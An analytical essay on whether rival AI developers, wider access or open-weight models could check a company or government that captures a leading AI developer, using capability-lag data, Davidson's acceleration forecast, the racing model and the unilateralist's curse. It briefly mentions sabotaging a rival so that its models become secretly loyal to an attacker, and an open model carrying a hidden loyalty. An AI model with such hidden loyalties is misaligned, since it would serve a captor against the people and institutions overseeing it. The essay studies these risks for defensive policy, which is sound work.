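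An equally good model isn't enough to stop a captured company that has far more computers. Forethought estimates that a leading company in 2030 could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI system that matched a human expert. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many. The leader might also attack first, by hacking a competitor to ruin its training runs or make its models secretly loyal to the leader. Forethought considers such attacks risky for the attacker, but more likely if the government supports them.

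The third condition depends on who the captor is. A chief executive who turned an AI company against the state would face the state itself, a much stronger opponent than any competitor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a government starts with far more force than a company, can monitor it and can take it over. If the government is the captor, all of its country's developers are within its reach. The same note suggests that foreign governments, which are beyond that reach, could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model weights. That would be an extremely dangerous way to restore a balance of power, and a foreign government might want the weights for itself more than it wanted to protect another country's constitution.

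Rival developers have few lawful ways to stop a captured one. In the United States, breaking into a competitor's computers is a crime, even if the competitor is committing a more serious crime. A company can warn others and offer its help, but someone else has to act. If the president is the captor, the company would do better to go to Congress or a state attorney general than to the Justice Department, which works for him.

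### How a few months could become three years

The rivals' lag matters more if AI progress suddenly accelerates. Forethought's coup report cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of how fast progress might be once AI does all the work of AI research. He gave a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at the rates of the time, within the first four months, which is nine times as fast.

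Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader automates its research. The follower needs four months at the ordinary pace to do the same, and by then the leader has made three years' worth of progress. Forethought compares this gap to the one between GPT-2, a 2019 model whose text often became incoherent within a page, and ChatGPT. The follower can then speed up too, but if the leader keeps its pace, the follower will stay four months behind, a gap still equal to three years of ordinary progress. It catches up only if the leader slows down, for instance because the easy improvements have run out.

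This forecast leaves a 60 percent chance that the first four months would bring less progress than that. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which presents Davidson's fuller analysis, objected that its 40 pages of simulation and economic modeling did not stress enough how crude the estimates were. The objection is fair, but a much smaller acceleration would also matter. If progress were three times as fast as usual, a developer four months behind would be behind by a year of ordinary progress.

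### The gaps in late 2026

The leading companies' models have been close in capability for some time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the record holder among reasoning models from March 31, 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later. In November 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 scored 17 points lower when Epoch's staff graded the two models by hand on tasks from their own work. Two companies can therefore score about the same on standard tests even when one has a clearly better model for a particular job, which could include planning or resisting a coup.

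Downloadable models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best downloadable model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If frontier developers had been improving their models nine times as fast, lags of 93 and 177 days would represent about 2.3 and 4.4 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

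Other measurements show a somewhat longer lag than Kimi's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

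These figures all compare public models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used its matching model internally for two months before releasing it, Kimi would really have been about four months behind in early November, and someone who captured Anthropic would have had the private model.

Google DeepMind's recent statements differ on whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating parts of it. In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's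 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. If coding takes 20 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes about 22 percent faster. An executive could truthfully call that a major help, while a safety team looking for a break in the trend might find nothing significant. An executive also has a commercial reason to sound impressive. Neither statement describes the full automation in Davidson's forecast, since about 88 percent of Google's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. But the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, so Google's October finding could soon be out of date.

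### Three ways to preserve a check

A country can try to keep several leading developers. It can also give more people access to the best systems, or let companies publish model weights for anyone to download.

| Approach | What people outside the captured company would have | How a captor might respond | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several leading developers | Separate models, computers and experts | Buy, threaten or sabotage each company | More sets of weights and research secrets to protect |
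| Wider access to the best systems | The leader's own abilities, on the leader's computers | Cut users off, or read what they ask | More users who might misuse a dangerous model |
| Downloadable models | Copies that nobody can recall | Stay ahead with a newer model | Criminals and hostile states keep their copies too |

Several developers give the strongest protection when their capabilities are similar, because each can investigate another without needing permission to use that developer's models. But their capabilities may not stay similar. Forethought warns that a company with a large lead could extend it by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. A licensing requirement is one such restriction, so a leader might support a strict one to stay ahead.

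Wider access to AI capabilities can be a safeguard even if there is only one developer. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups. For example, Congress's investigators, the courts' security staff and a few universities could get each new model on the same day as the company's executives. If the executives then used it to look for weaknesses in government software, these groups could look for the same weaknesses and repair them. Forethought also suggests letting many companies adapt a single project's models and compete to sell them, but considers this less robust than having several projects. A single project can stop sharing its models by changing its policy, which is harder for a company that needs customers to survive.

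Giving more users access adds little risk of theft, because the weights would stay in the same few data centers. The greater danger is that one of the new users, or someone who steals a user's password, misuses the model. The company can reduce this risk by checking who its users are and recording what they do. But someone who captured the company could use the same records to see what the opposition was asking about, and could close the opposition's accounts on the day of the coup.

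One remedy is to give a copy of the model's weights, and enough computers to run it, to an institution that the company does not control. Whoever captured the company could not switch this copy off. But thieves would have another site to attack, and the copy would become outdated. If AI progress sped up ninefold, a copy that was three months old would be as far behind as a 27-month-old copy at the earlier pace.

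Nobody can switch off a downloadable model once thousands of people have it, because an official would have to find every copy, including those abroad. But running a large model takes expensive hardware, which most people would rent from a cloud company, and an official could pressure that company instead. Outsiders can also study a downloadable model's internals, although this doesn't reveal what is inside the leading developer's unpublished model.

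How much an older model helps depends on what the captor is doing. A journalist sorting through leaked documents, or a judge's clerk checking a doubtful emergency order, may do well enough with a model from three months ago. Someone defending a military network may not, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the older model can't find.

Publishing a model's weights creates a permanent security risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost ordinary criminals could afford. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in summer 2026 and decided against one.

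For Americans, much of this protection would also come from China, because the best downloadable model is Chinese. An American opposition movement that relied on it would have to trust that the model had no hidden loyalty of its own. If the movement had only Amazon's model, it would be another three months behind.

### The racing model

Having more developers can also make a disaster more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models *n* teams competing to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

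A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1. More teams therefore means less safety. Cutting a few precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

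If μ = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, three teams would each choose a safety level of two-thirds, making the chance of disaster 33 percent. Ten teams would each choose one-fifth, making it 80 percent. Halving the enmity would lead three teams to take every precaution and reduce the risk to zero, but with ten teams the risk would still be 60 percent.

The result changes if all the teams can see one another's capabilities. The leader then needs to worry about only the second-place team, and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, again capped at 1. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is at its maximum, the risk is 90 percent, whether there are two teams or ten. A license that closed every company below second place would not change that risk. Larger fields are still more dangerous on average, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the average risk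 is 53 percent for three teams and 82 percent for ten.

Both figures are higher than when the teams knew nothing. This is a problem for anyone who wants rivals to monitor each other, because the disclosures that would help a company notice a capture would also reveal exactly how close the race is.

The model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything, every precaution costs speed and no regulator intervenes. Real AI companies release one product after another, and a careless one can lose customers or face a lawsuit. The disaster in the model is an AI accident, whereas a coup is deliberate. Still, a company in a close race has the same temptation to skip its internal safeguards. The model's remedy is to stop teams from choosing their own *s*. If a law set the same high *s* for all ten, the number of teams would matter much less.

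### The unilateralist's curse

A careful company that doesn't want to race can still make a mistake that affects everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of people who share the same goals, any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. Each person separately estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if it seems that it would. The person with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is badly wrong.

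Suppose publishing the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen would be harmful, and each company that has such a model has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is 27 percent with three companies and 65 percent with ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each member of such a group give weight to the others' judgment, for instance by following a majority vote. If the three companies followed a majority vote, the chance of publication would fall to 2.8 percent.

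These calculations assume that the companies' errors are independent. In practice, the companies read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes weaken the curse, but they also make a majority vote less effective against it.

A developer might wrongly conclude that a competitor has been captured and sabotage its computers. If each developer has a 2 percent chance of doing this in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent with three developers and 18 percent with ten. But having more developers also makes a real capture more likely to be exposed. If each rival has a 30 percent chance of finding and publishing proof, two rivals have a 51 percent chance of exposing it and nine have a 96 percent chance. A sensible rule would therefore make it easy for a single company to take evidence to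 a court but hard for it to do anything irreversible on its own.

### When a few companies act together

Rival developers can check one another only as long as they keep competing. Economists have long expected agreements among competitors to hold better when there are fewer competitors. Suppose the companies in a market make $12 billion a year in total profit and agree to share it equally. With three companies, each gets $4 billion. A company that breaks the agreement might take the whole $12 billion for a year before the others retaliate, which equals three years of its usual share. With ten companies, breaking the agreement would bring in ten years' share, so it would be much more tempting.

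Leading AI developers could agree to keep their newest models for internal use. Each company's executives would then have exclusive access to systems far better than the public's, with no pressure from a competitor to release them. The developers could also agree not to hire researchers whom the others had dismissed. These agreements would remove most of the protection that people expected from having three developers, even if none of them had been captured.

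Some agreements between developers would be valuable. In the racing model, every team would be better off if all of them slowed down together, and three companies can arrange that more easily than ten. But a pause for safety and a conspiracy against customers can look alike to outsiders, since both keep better products off the market.

The outcome of a lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 depends on this question. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

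The suit is weak evidence that the companies have conspired. American courts generally require proof of an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives usually aren't enough. But the suit may make company lawyers more cautious about contact with competitors, including contact that would help stop a captured developer. If Google and OpenAI both suspected that Anthropic's management had been compromised, they might want to compare evidence and jointly refuse to do business with it. If they were wrong, Anthropic could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

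A waiver could permit such talks, but it would also give the officials who granted it some influence over the companies, especially if they could withdraw it at will. Congress could instead write the permission into law, limit it to subjects such as testing and security incidents, and require the companies to keep records that a court could inspect. The permission would not cover prices, hiring, or decisions to withhold a model from the public for commercial reasons.
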